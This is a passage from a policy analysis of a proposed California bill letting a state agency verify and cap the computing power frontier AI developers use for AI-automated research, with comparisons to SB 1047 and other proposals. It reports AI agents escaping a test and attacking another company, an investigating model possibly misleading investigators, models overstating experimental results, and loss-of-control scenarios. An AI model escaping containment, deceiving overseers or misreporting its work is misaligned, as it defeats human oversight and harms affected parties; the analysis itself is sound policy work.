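If every monthly check of five developers cost that much, the total would be $24 million a year, or $4.8 million for each company. That is just under 1% of revenue for a company at SB 53's $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. The comparison is rough because METR was investigating what agents did and why, whereas a monthly check would mostly involve totals and samples. The estimate also leaves out salaries and the cost of building the record system. Still, expense alone seems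 a weak argument against checking companies of this size.

The shortage of qualified auditors is a stronger objection. BSA | The Software Alliance, an industry group, told the California Senate Judiciary Committee that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, rules for auditors' conduct and sufficient resources. AB 1405 now addresses auditors' conduct, but the other two problems remain. After Newsom signed the laws, BSA repeated its concern about unfinished standards, MLex reported. Oakland Privacy, which supported AB 1405, responded to the concern about finding auditors by arguing that people move into new markets once there is work for them.

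That reply is plausible over several years, but demand for audits is about to rise quickly. Illinois's audits begin in January 2028, and another new California law, SB 1119, requires independent child safety audits of companion chatbot companies, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Under SB 813, GovOps must avoid duplicate work where practicable by accepting reports prepared for similar requirements. An Illinois audit could therefore save some effort in California, but it wouldn't verify a developer's monthly computing figures.

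AI could do much of the reading, as it did for METR. But a version of the model METR used had taken part in the breach, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote METR's report, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge said the field was "using unproven and currently flawed tools to supplement completely inadequate human time".

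Using another company's model to examine a developer's records would reduce this conflict, though it could send the developer's secrets to a competitor. An openly available model running on the developer's own premises would avoid both problems, even if it were somewhat less capable. Human evaluators should still choose the samples and check some of the model's answers.

### Auditors paid by the companies they audit

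OpenAI, the company under investigation, supplied the tool METR used and also paid for the AI processing. Nothing in TNW's account suggests that this changed METR's findings, but an evaluator with less of a reputation to protect might be more willing to please a client.

SB 813 lets assessors accept market-rate payment from the companies they assess, but not payment that depends on the result, such as a bonus for a favourable report. An assessor could still go easy on a developer in the hope of keeping the contract, and would have more income to lose with a monthly contract than with a single annual audit.

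Charging developers a fee and letting CalOES choose the evaluators would weaken this incentive, especially if the agency rotated them every two years. A company could still object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest, but it could not replace one for being strict. The European Union already appoints experts to advise on its AI law, and 60 people joined its scientific panel in June 2026. California would have only about five companies to cover, so it could probably assign evaluators more easily than a state that had to match hundreds of auditors with clients.

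### Whether to check every month

Monthly verification would be much more frequent than Illinois's annual audits. Evaluators would have only a few weeks to account for the chips, draw a sample and resolve disputes before starting again. A rushed evaluator might accept the company's explanation of a borderline job because the next report was due.

Annual checks would come too late for the decisions CalOES would have to make. Tamarack's research share rose from 58% in January to 68% in March. If an evaluator did not examine those figures until the following January, the agency would have relied on numbers that might be wrong for most of the year.

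Focal News reported that CalOES would adjust its limits quarterly, so the state could keep monthly publication and have evaluators check each quarter's reports together. Five companies would need 20 checks a year instead of 60. Once a year, an evaluator could examine the whole record system, including the scheduler and the chip inventory. The quarterly checks could cover sampled jobs and unexplained changes. Developers would not know which jobs the evaluator would choose, so they would have to keep accurate records throughout the quarter.

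## Limits on using AI to build more capable AI

The case for limiting recursive self-improvement is that AI could speed up its own development until people can no longer test or control the results. Becker's bill would let CalOES slow that process with adjustable limits, while State Senator Jerry McNerney and Congressman Ro Khanna want to pause it. In autumn 2026, AI companies reported that AI was doing more of their research, but gave conflicting accounts of whether this had sped up progress.

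### From faster research to a loss of control

The argument begins with the cycle in which each model helps to build the next one sooner.

If a company took 12 months to build a new model, and each model cut the time needed to build the next by a quarter, the first six models would take 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1, 3.8 and 2.8 months. If safety testing took three months, the sixth model would be ready a little over three years after the start, before testers had finished with the fifth.

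This example assumes that the research gets no harder. If each model also took a third more work than the last, the two effects would cancel out and every wait would be 12 months. Progress speeds up only if AI's help grows faster than the difficulty of the research.

Shorter waits threaten human control because a company might use a model to build its successor before anyone knows whether the model is safe. A flaw could then pass to the next model through the training work the older model did, and engineers who check only a sample of that work could miss it. According to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026), Newsom's office warned in November that self-improvement without strict checks could lead to more frequent dangerous incidents, and even to people no longer being able to see or control AI development.

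The last step, from flawed models to a loss of control, is the least certain. A flawed model might just be unreliable. To escape control for good, it would have to act against its developer's wishes and keep people from shutting it down. OpenAI's agents got out of a test in July and attacked another company for days, which is evidence that developers can lose control temporarily. The incident is much weaker evidence that a model could resist people determined to stop it.

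The waiting period in Becker's bill most directly addresses the middle of this argument. If CalOES made the company in the example wait 90 days before using a new model for research, testers would have about three months to test it, no matter how fast the research became. The wait would help only if the company did the testing and acted on the results.

### Is it an existential risk?

Becker has spoken of an "existential risk", a term that usually means a danger of human extinction or of people permanently losing the ability to shape their future. His remark about AI controlling humans suggests he means the second. His office, however, presents the bill as consumer protection meant to ensure that "AI safety keeps pace with innovation".

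"There's actually a civilizational extinction risk," Khanna told CNBC, as Stan reported. An Anthropic researcher said on resigning that there was a chance AI could wipe out humanity, according to Leathley. Anthropic has warned that recursive self-improvement could lead people to lose control of AI in ways nobody yet fully understands, Focal News reported.

A company's warning about AI can also make its products sound powerful, so it is not neutral evidence. But concern is widespread among the people who build these systems. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Signatories had to agree only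 that the world should be able to slow down if necessary, not that extinction was likely.

In September, President Donald Trump rejected the description and called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). By early November he was less dismissive and told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026).

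The argument concerns models that nobody has built yet, and past losses are a poor guide to what those models could do. This weakens an objection that a more careful sceptic could raise, that the damage so far has been small compared with the predictions. ptd suggests that the most damaging AI attack to date was a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which cost roughly $3 billion to $6 billion, a serious crime but nowhere near a threat to civilisation.

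Legislators can support Becker's bill without settling the dispute over extinction, because CalOES could act if it found that the pace of AI threatened security or developers' ability to control their systems. Leonie Kessler of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, warned that runaway self-improvement could lead to large-scale cyberattacks on government, according to Focal News. Someone who thinks extinction is far-fetched could still support a limit for that reason. The disagreement matters more for how strict the limit should be, since a small chance of extinction could justify a stricter limit than a higher risk of cyberattacks would.

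### How much AI research AI can do

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they received in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents did this without help. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

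The increase is large, but it doesn't mean that AI did 46% of OpenAI's research. Researchers choose which tasks to hand over, and they may have become better at picking ones that agents can do. They may also have started handing over harder tasks, in which case the figures understate the improvement. Two to four hours is also short compared with a months-long research project, where an early mistake can spoil the work that follows.

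OpenAI's staff find the agents useful. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. In September the company said it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If Becker's bill took effect on 1 January 2028, CalOES would have received at most two monthly reports by 1 March.

In October, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The company's internal index of model capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment.

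A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He was using the term broadly, to mean AI helping to build its successors. Both statements could be true if AI's help had offset the growing difficulty of the research, keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. Still, statements from one company within two months could support either conclusion, which is awkward for a regulator.

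Automating a large share of a project might speed it up only a little, because the work left to people still takes as long as before. If AI does half of a project ten times as fast and people do the other half at their usual speed, the project takes 55% of the original time, which makes it about 1.8 times as fast. If AI does nine tenths of the project at that speed, it takes 19% of the original time and is more than five times as fast. Most of the gain comes late, when AI takes over the last tasks that people were doing.

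If CalOES waited for a clear rise in the pace of AI progress before making its findings under the test in Becker's bill, it might see little change for years and then have only a few months to respond. Tracking the share of AI research tasks that still need a person would give it an earlier warning.

Inventing better training methods is one of the tasks AI still struggles with. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. Both could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%.

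Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. A company would have to repeat the experiments to check such claims, which would slow it down, and skipping the check could be dangerous. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are little evidence of whether they could have invented it. The study covers only one problem, but it is evidence against the idea that AI could already run the whole cycle by itself.

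In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms (methods of building and training models) have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

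Kaplan's findings support limiting the computing power used for research instead of the size of training runs. A limit on large training runs would not have covered most of the new Claude models, while a limit on research computing would also slow the search for better methods. That search is increasingly automated, because AI already leads part of Anthropic's research and development.

### How long a 20% cap would last

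ptd notes that plans for pacing AI have often asked companies to hold research below 20% of their computing power. Becker's bill has no reported number, but 20% is a useful one for testing how a cap on a share would work as the industry grows.

The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that better algorithms make AI about six times as efficient each year. As an illustration rather than a forecast, the table applies both growth rates to a company that starts with 100 units of computing power and always uses its full 20% allowance.

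| Time since the cap began | Total computing power | Research allowed at 20% | Equivalent at the starting efficiency | Cap needed to keep research at 20 units | Cap needed to keep the equivalent at 20 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 20 | 20 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 months | 126 | 25 | 39 | 15.9% | 10.2% |
| 6 months | 158 | 32 | 77 | 12.6% | 5.2% |
| 9 months | 199 | 40 | 152 | 10.1% | 2.6% |
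| 12 months | 250 | 50 | 300 | 8% | 1.3% |

After a year, the company could use 50 units for research without exceeding the cap. Its algorithms would be six times as efficient, so those 50 units would do work that once needed 300. The company could do 15 times as much research even though the limit on the share had not changed.

Quarterly review could correct for the new chips fairly easily. The monthly reports would show CalOES how a company divided its computing power. If they also gave the total, the agency could lower the cap to 8% over the year or limit research to 20 units.

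Better algorithms would be much harder to correct for. CalOES would need to know how much computing power a company now uses to reach a given level of capability, which companies guard closely. Evaluators could measure this with a standard test each quarter, but the results would arrive after the company had improved its algorithms again. In the table, the amount of research the company can do almost doubles every three months.

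Full correction would also lower the cap to 1.3% within a year, which the company could reasonably call a ban. CalOES might slow the growth instead of stopping it. For example, if it let the equivalent amount of research double in a year, the cap would fall to about 2.7%.

The illustration probably overstates the problem. The sixfold figure measures how efficiently companies can produce a given level of capability, and experiments may not become more informative at the same rate. A strict cap would also slow the discovery of better algorithms, though a company could still learn from published research and from rivals the law does not cover. The figure for chips measures worldwide sales each quarter, so one company's total could grow faster or slower.

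An unadjusted cap would still slow a company at first. In Dean and Larsen's example, research falls from 66% of computing power to 20%, a cut of about 70%. Under Tadepalli's formula for research output, that cut would reduce the same researchers' output by about 42%. With total computing power growing 2.5-fold a year, research would have as much computing power as before the cut after about 16 months.

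The cap would have a larger effect on a company that had automated more of its research. Human researchers can keep working with fewer chips, but AI researchers need chips to run. If AI did all the work, cutting research computing by 70% would cut both the experiments and the number of AI researchers to plan them, so output would fall by about 70%. This favours Becker's approach, because the cap would constrain companies more as the danger it is meant to address grew.

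### Three ways to limit self-improvement

Khanna's planned federal Human Control Over AI Act would go much further than McNerney's pause and oversight bills. Its ban would cover recursive self-improvement and any model that alters its own main goals or the controls people use to contain it and shut it down. Stan described its terms from a summary Khanna shared with CNBC.

| | Becker's bill | McNerney's bills | Khanna's plan |
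|---|---|---|---|
| Basic approach | Adjustable limits | Temporary pause | Ban with a route to approval |
| What starts it | Findings by CalOES | The law itself, as described | The law itself, as described |
| What ends it | CalOES can change limits every quarter | Not reported | Federal safeguards and an agency's approval |
| Who checks | Independent evaluators | Outside evaluators | Auditors inside every frontier lab |
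| Reported penalties | None | None | Criminal penalties for some acts by employees |

Becker's approach suits the mixed evidence on how fast AI research is speeding up, because CalOES could start with a light limit and tighten it as the evidence changed. But it depends on CalOES acting quickly against well-funded companies, using information that those companies mostly control. If CalOES did nothing, the companies would only have to publish reports.

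A moratorium avoids that problem because no official has to decide to start it. It would also give CalOES time to hire specialists and learn to read the companies' reports. Its weakness is the end date. If the pause ended after a year without any improvement in safety testing, companies would resume with more chips and better algorithms than before. If legislators kept extending it, it would in effect become a ban.

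Khanna's proposed ban would end when certain conditions are met rather than on a set date. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) calls the ban temporary, but it could last indefinitely if Congress never set up the safeguards or the new agency never approved anything. The agency would also license the training and deployment of models, so companies would need permission for much more than AI self-improvement.

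Other proposals are stricter or looser than these three. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence, usually defined as AI far more capable than people, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The Office of Senator Scott Wiener published a call for companies to pace themselves through an independently verified agreement. The three main frontier AI bills in Congress would let a new regulator block dangerous models, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford explained in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would only track self-improving AI.

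California could combine the two state designs. A short moratorium could cover the riskiest form of self-improvement, such as letting a model start large training runs without a person's approval, while CalOES adjusted limits on everything else. The Legislature would have to write the bills together, because CalOES could not sensibly set a 20% cap on an activity that another law had banned.

### Where to draw the line

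The definition of recursive self-improvement matters much more for a pause or ban than for an adjustable limit. Newsom's November recommendations concern a model that can design its own successor "without human input", as Newsroom America put it. Kavukcuoglu uses the term more broadly, to include AI that helps people build the next model.

A moratorium that covers only self-improvement without human input might have no effect on DeepMind today, because about 88% of its code changes still needed a person. This narrow definition would also be easy to evade. A moratorium on any AI that helps to build its successor could stop work across the company, because AI writes most of its production code. A ban that broad would probably be too disruptive to pass.

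Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, praised Newsom's recommendations for including a ban on recursive self-improvement, according to Newsroom America. But the report itself recommended only a standby power to impose a cap.

A better approach would be to list the activities the law restricts. For example, legislators could require a person to approve any training run above a certain size, or stop a model from changing the tests that its successor must pass. Khanna's summary partly does this by naming changes to a model's objectives, containment and shutdown controls. Evaluators could use records to check compliance, without having to decide how much human involvement is enough. The list would need regular updates, because researchers will find uses of AI that legislators did not anticipate.

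If Becker's bill defined frontier models by SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations, a delay that applied only to new frontier models would not have covered most of the Claude models released in 2026. The monthly reports would still apply to Anthropic, because it would remain a large frontier developer as long as it had trained some model above the threshold. For the delay to cover those Claude models, legislators would have to define its scope by a model's capabilities, or by comparison with the company's best existing model.

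### Catching violations

AI self-improvement happens inside a company, where customers and the public cannot see it. A developer breaking a ban would use the same chips, offices and software as one obeying it, so evaluators would have to find out what the models were doing and whether anyone had approved it.

Khanna proposes putting independent auditors inside every frontier lab and having them report directly to the new federal agency. Individual employees would also face criminal penalties if they disabled safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment, or knowingly deployed an unauthorised system. An engineer has little personal reason to fear a fine on a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but would think hard before risking prosecution. The offences would need careful wording, because engineers sometimes turn off logging to repair it, and staff who fear prosecution may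 hide honest mistakes.

The outside evaluators in McNerney's oversight bill would probably come from his SB 813. He first presented SB 813 as a way to create third-party panels of AI experts and academics, according to his office's *McNerney Introduces Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*. The state may not be ready to designate any evaluators before 2028, so if a moratorium began sooner, there might be nobody qualified to check compliance.

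Becker's cap has the advantage that an evaluator can measure computing power more easily than intentions. But a small team with an efficient method might make a major advance with very little computing power. CalOES would need the authority to restrict how companies automate research as well as to cap computing power. Whistleblowers would also matter, but SB 53's specific protection excludes many ordinary researchers who might notice a model running its own experiments.

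### Moving the work elsewhere

A company could try to avoid a California limit by doing the restricted research somewhere else. Moving computing jobs is easy, since many of the largest data centres are already in other states. A law that counted only chips in California would miss much of the work it was meant to limit.

Becker's bill could avoid this by applying to a developer's worldwide computing power as a condition of operating in California. To escape the limits, a company would then have to move its people too, or give up business in the state. Researchers have homes and families in the Bay Area, and many could find another job there. Attorney General Bonta has argued that California has a particular responsibility to lead because the industry is based there. Having the industry in the state also gives California more leverage than other states would have.

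California has less leverage over internal research than over products. A company could set up a separate firm in another state, do its automated research there and sell nothing in California until it had a finished model. Legislators could respond by defining "developer" to include affiliated companies and by requiring a record of how any model sold in California was built. Courts would have to decide whether a state may regulate research beyond its borders in this way.

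Relocation would also take time and attract attention, so a company would be less likely to move in response to a light limit than to a ban. If CalOES capped research slightly below what a company was already doing, the company would lose less by complying than by moving hundreds of people. A moratorium on all AI-assisted research would make moving more attractive. Companies couldn't avoid Khanna's federal ban by moving to another state, but it would give them a stronger reason to consider moving abroad.

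### Competition with China

Trump's condition that guardrails should not leave the United States far behind China reflects the most common political objection to slowing AI down. If American companies obey a limit and Chinese companies do not, a Chinese developer could be the first to build a system that improves itself. The world would face the same danger, and California would have less influence over the response.

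How quickly Chinese developers could catch up with American ones depends on the size of the American lead and the strictness of the limit. Suppose Chinese developers are six months behind and would otherwise advance at the same speed. If a limit halved the speed of American progress, they would catch up in 12 months, and if it stopped American progress, they would catch up in six. The true times would probably be longer, because Chinese companies learn from American models and research, and slower American progress would give them less to learn from.

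Becker's adjustable limits handle this better than a fixed-length moratorium because CalOES could loosen them if the lead over China shrank. But companies could also cite every new Chinese model as a reason to raise the cap, and CalOES would have trouble judging the claim. As an emergency services office, it has no particular expertise in foreign AI programmes and would probably depend on federal intelligence that it might not get.

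Supporters of a limit can reply that winning the race has little value if the winner cannot control what it builds. This argument is persuasive when applied to self-improvement that nobody can supervise. It is less persuasive when applied to the AI-assisted research that companies do today, which gives them a real advantage at a risk they can still partly manage. The argument also doesn't settle what to do about a rival that takes the risk anyway.

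An international agreement would be the best way to limit dangerous AI development in rival countries. Khanna, the top Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, would ask the administration to negotiate binding agreements with China and other rivals, and to use selective export controls to discourage them from developing dangerous systems, according to Stan. The controls could slow Chinese developers by restricting their access to advanced chips, but might also make these countries less willing to negotiate.

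California cannot make treaties or control exports, so Becker's bill could contribute only indirectly to an international agreement limiting AI self-improvement. Any such agreement would need a way to check how each side used its computing power, and no country has much experience with this. If evaluators could verify monthly reports from five competing American companies without exposing their secrets, negotiators would have a tested method to offer. China would still have to let inspectors in, and getting it to agree would be much harder than getting companies to comply with a California law.

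## The 2024 veto of SB 1047 and this bill's chances

Becker's bill has a better chance of becoming law than SB 1047 did. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill, an earlier attempt to give California real power over frontier models, in September 2024. His administration now recommends some of the powers he rejected, along with a standby cap like the one in Becker's bill. But Governor-elect Xavier Becerra will probably be the one to decide whether to sign the bill, and his promises on AI safety have not so far included a limit on computing power.

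### What SB 1047 required

Senator Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers to take precautions before training a model. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power. It had no revenue test, so it would have applied even to a start-up with no customers.

A developer would have needed strong cybersecurity, a written safety protocol and the ability to promptly shut down every copy of the model it controlled. It would have had to publish a redacted version of the protocol, and the attorney general could have asked for the full version. From January 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year.

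SB 1047's strictest rule would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Such harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer could have used such a model internally only to train and test it or to comply with the law.

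That rule would have stopped a developer from using such a model to work on its successor. The safety protocol would also have had to address the possibility of someone using a model to create another one in a dangerous way. SB 1047 therefore covered part of the problem that Becker's bill targets, two years before recursive self-improvement became a major issue in Sacramento.

SB 1047 also defined reportable incidents more broadly than SB 53 does. Even if nobody was hurt, an incident counted if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, for example because a model acted on its own or a developer's technical controls failed critically. The case that the Hugging Face breach was reportable would have been much stronger under that definition, though OpenAI could have disputed whether the breach raised the risk of critical harm.

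SB 1047's penalties would have been far larger than SB 53's maximum of $1 million. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), which analysed a June version of the bill, the attorney general could have sought up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $500 million, the maximums would have been $50 million and $150 million.

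### The votes and the campaign

The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024. Wiener then changed it in response to criticism. The June version would have created a Frontier Model Division to accredit auditors and charge fees, but the final text left it out. The June version also required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that they would prevent critical harm, while the final text required them to take "reasonable care" to prevent it. One change made the bill stricter by moving the first audits from 2028 to 2026.

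The Assembly passed the bill 48-16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the changes 30-9 the next day. Opposition in the Senate had grown from one vote to nine, even though the bill had become milder in most respects. The Assembly's 48 votes were six short of the 54 needed to override a veto.

The sponsors of SB 1047 were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, now called Encode. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported the bill, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

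OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, along with trade groups including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle the issue. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California also asked Newsom to veto the bill, including Ro Khanna, who now wants to ban self-improving AI.

Much of the opposition to SB 1047 came from people who build on openly released models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot shut down the copies others have downloaded, and critics feared that the bill would make companies stop publishing weights. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that the shutdown duty covered only models the developer controlled. The critics' concern was still reasonable, because a developer would have had to consider what others might do with modified copies.

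### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous.

Newsom also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions. He wanted rules that could adapt to a young technology and were based on evidence about what AI systems could do and how they were developing. He warned that the bill could hold back useful innovation.

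Newsom accepted that California might have to act alone, which left room for another bill. He did not say that the state should leave the matter to Congress or wait for a catastrophe.

### The working group and a narrower law

Newsom asked three experts to help the state develop a better approach: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047.

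Their working group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June 2025. The report took no position on any bill. It recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that the state protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports, and that outside experts be able to evaluate models. It argued that lawmakers knew too little about what went on inside AI companies to write detailed safety standards, so they should start with rules that produced better information.

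The group also addressed Newsom's complaint about size. It found training computation useful as a first filter but recommended combining it with other measures, such as a model's abilities and how widely people used it.

SB 53 began with whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster, two of the less disputed parts of SB 1047. After the report came out, Wiener added the disclosure and incident-reporting rules, but he did not bring back SB 1047's duty of reasonable care or its ban on using unreasonably dangerous models. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

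The working group was only part of the reason the law was narrower. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that safety and liability provisions were dropped after lobbying by the technology industry. The companies could point to the emphasis on transparency in the working group's report, but that report had also supported outside evaluation, which SB 53 did not require.

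### How Becker's bill compares

| | SB 1047, as passed | Becker's bill, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Large frontier developers, perhaps five companies |
| Main duties | Safety protocol, shutdown ability, yearly audits, incident reports | Monthly reports on computing power, with independent verification |
| Internal use of models | Banned for most purposes if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | CalOES could limit or delay it |
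| State power | Attorney general could sue | CalOES could cap research, require safety work and slow automation |
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care, enforced by the attorney general | None reported |

SB 1047 was about whether a particular model was too dangerous to use, while Becker's bill is about how fast a company builds the next one. Suppose Tamarack, the hypothetical developer, has a model that designs most of its experiments. Under SB 1047, Tamarack would first have judged for itself whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If it reasonably concluded that the risk was low, it could have automated its research as quickly as it liked. Under Becker's bill, CalOES could slow that research without showing that the model was dangerous.

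Becker's bill would therefore give the state more control over development than SB 1047 would have, but SB 1047 would have done more to hold developers responsible for harm their models caused. The accounts of Becker's bill describe nothing that would make it easier to hold a company responsible if it stayed within the bill's limits and still caused a disaster.

The committee that reviewed SB 1047 defended it partly by pointing out that it created no licensing system and did not ban models above a certain size. The committee also called its requirements "not onerous". Becker's supporters will find it harder to say the same of his bill, because it is meant to let the state slow companies down.

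### Which objections still apply

Newsom's complaint about size still applies, because Becker's bill would cover a few large developers and a smaller company with an efficient method could escape it. The complaint is stronger now than in 2024, since Anthropic has trained frontier models with fewer than 10^26 operations. But Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same computing threshold and adds a revenue test, so he no longer seems to regard the size problem as a reason to reject a bill.

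The complaint about how people use AI mostly doesn't apply to Becker's bill, because the bill would not regulate what customers do with a model. A weaker version still applies, because if CalOES capped all frontier research and development, the cap would slow harmless projects along with dangerous ones.

Becker's bill is much less vulnerable than SB 1047 was to a veto over adaptability or evidence. CalOES could change its limits every quarter and would have to make findings before imposing any. The monthly reports would supply some of the evidence that Newsom said was missing. He could still object that the required findings set too low a bar.

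Newsom's concern about innovation applies more strongly to Becker's bill, which would let the state slow companies deliberately, whereas SB 1047 might have slowed them as a side effect. If he vetoed SB 1047 mainly to protect the industry, he would have more reason to veto this bill.

The dispute over openly released models should matter less this time. Becker's bill, as reported, would restrict what developers do with their own chips and would not make them responsible for copies of their models other people download.

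### Newsom's change of course

In a September 2026 order on AI safety, Newsom convened a new group of experts and told agencies to speed up work on SB 813 and AB 1405, the two laws on outside assessors and auditors (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). This could make approved evaluators available sooner for Becker's bill.

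The advisers included Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who studies AI alignment and regulation, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. The resulting report, released in November, goes well beyond what the 2025 working group recommended:

- The state would set baseline safety standards that all AI companies must follow.
- Independent evaluators would test models during training, development and deployment.
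- Companies would need verified plans for shutting models down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state would have the power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

SB 1047 also included outside audits and a shutdown requirement, so Newsom's administration is now recommending versions of measures he vetoed. But the baseline standards would apply to every AI company, which is consistent with his 2024 complaint that SB 1047 covered only the largest models.

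The main change since the 2024 veto is the evidence. The case for SB 1047 rested largely on predictions, and the Assembly committee's analysis described the bill's target as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The Governor of California has since cited dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

On 1 December, Newsom said that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, and that he planned an order "amplifying" them. He did not name the lawmakers, but Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings*, pointed to proposals by Becker and McNerney. Newsom's statement comes close to endorsing Becker's bill, but he has little time left to help it.

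### What Becerra has promised

Becerra won the governorship in November and takes office in January. He avoided firm commitments on AI safety during the campaign but became more specific after the election. Wolffe reported that he called Newsom's report "a starting point that I will build on" and said he would move quickly with the Legislature on safety standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority".

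He also criticized letting companies assess themselves, saying trust comes from "verification, not pinky promises", according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). That is good news for the part of Becker's bill that requires outsiders to check developers' figures.

But Becerra's list leaves out the report's proposed cap on recursive self-improvement, the recommendation closest to the core of Becker's bill. He may have left it out only because he was briefly summarizing a long report. Still, the omission means he could veto a bill that limits research without breaking any promise he has made on AI safety.

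Becerra could also call a special session, which Newsom said would let the new laws take effect immediately. In a regular session, a bill can take effect immediately only as an urgency measure, which needs a two-thirds vote in each house. SB 1047 missed that margin in the Assembly.

### Who supports and opposes the bill

Apart from its sponsors, few organizations have taken a public position on Becker's bill. Neither the Focal News article of 8 December nor Data Governance Signal's summary reports a position from the leading AI companies, trade associations or unions.

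| Group | SB 1047 in 2024 | Becker's bill, as of 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | No position reported |
| Anthropic | Benefits probably outweighed costs | No position reported |
| Google | Opposed | No position reported |
| Meta | Opposed | No position reported |
| xAI | Its founder, Elon Musk, supported it | No position reported |
| Trade associations | Several opposed, including the Chamber of Commerce | No position reported |
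| Labor | SAG-AFTRA supported it | No position reported |
| Safety groups | Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode sponsored it | Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsor it |

The positions in the 2024 column are a poor guide to what these groups will do now. Khanna opposed SB 1047 but later proposed something much stricter, and OpenAI later backed mandatory audits in Illinois. The two bills also burden companies in different ways. A developer that objected to legal responsibility for its models might accept a cap that also applies to its rivals, and one that was content with audits might oppose any limit on its research.

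Anthropic wrote to Newsom in October about court orders against dangerous AI programs, and it has proposed publishing how developers divide their computing power. Neither amounts to support for letting a state agency limit that power.

Several safety groups praised Newsom's November report, but praising the report is different from backing Becker's bill. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside auditing of frontier AI, urged the governor to call a special session or use his existing powers, according to Newsroom America. Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, asked Newsom and the Legislature to put the report's recommendations into law.

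### What Californians think

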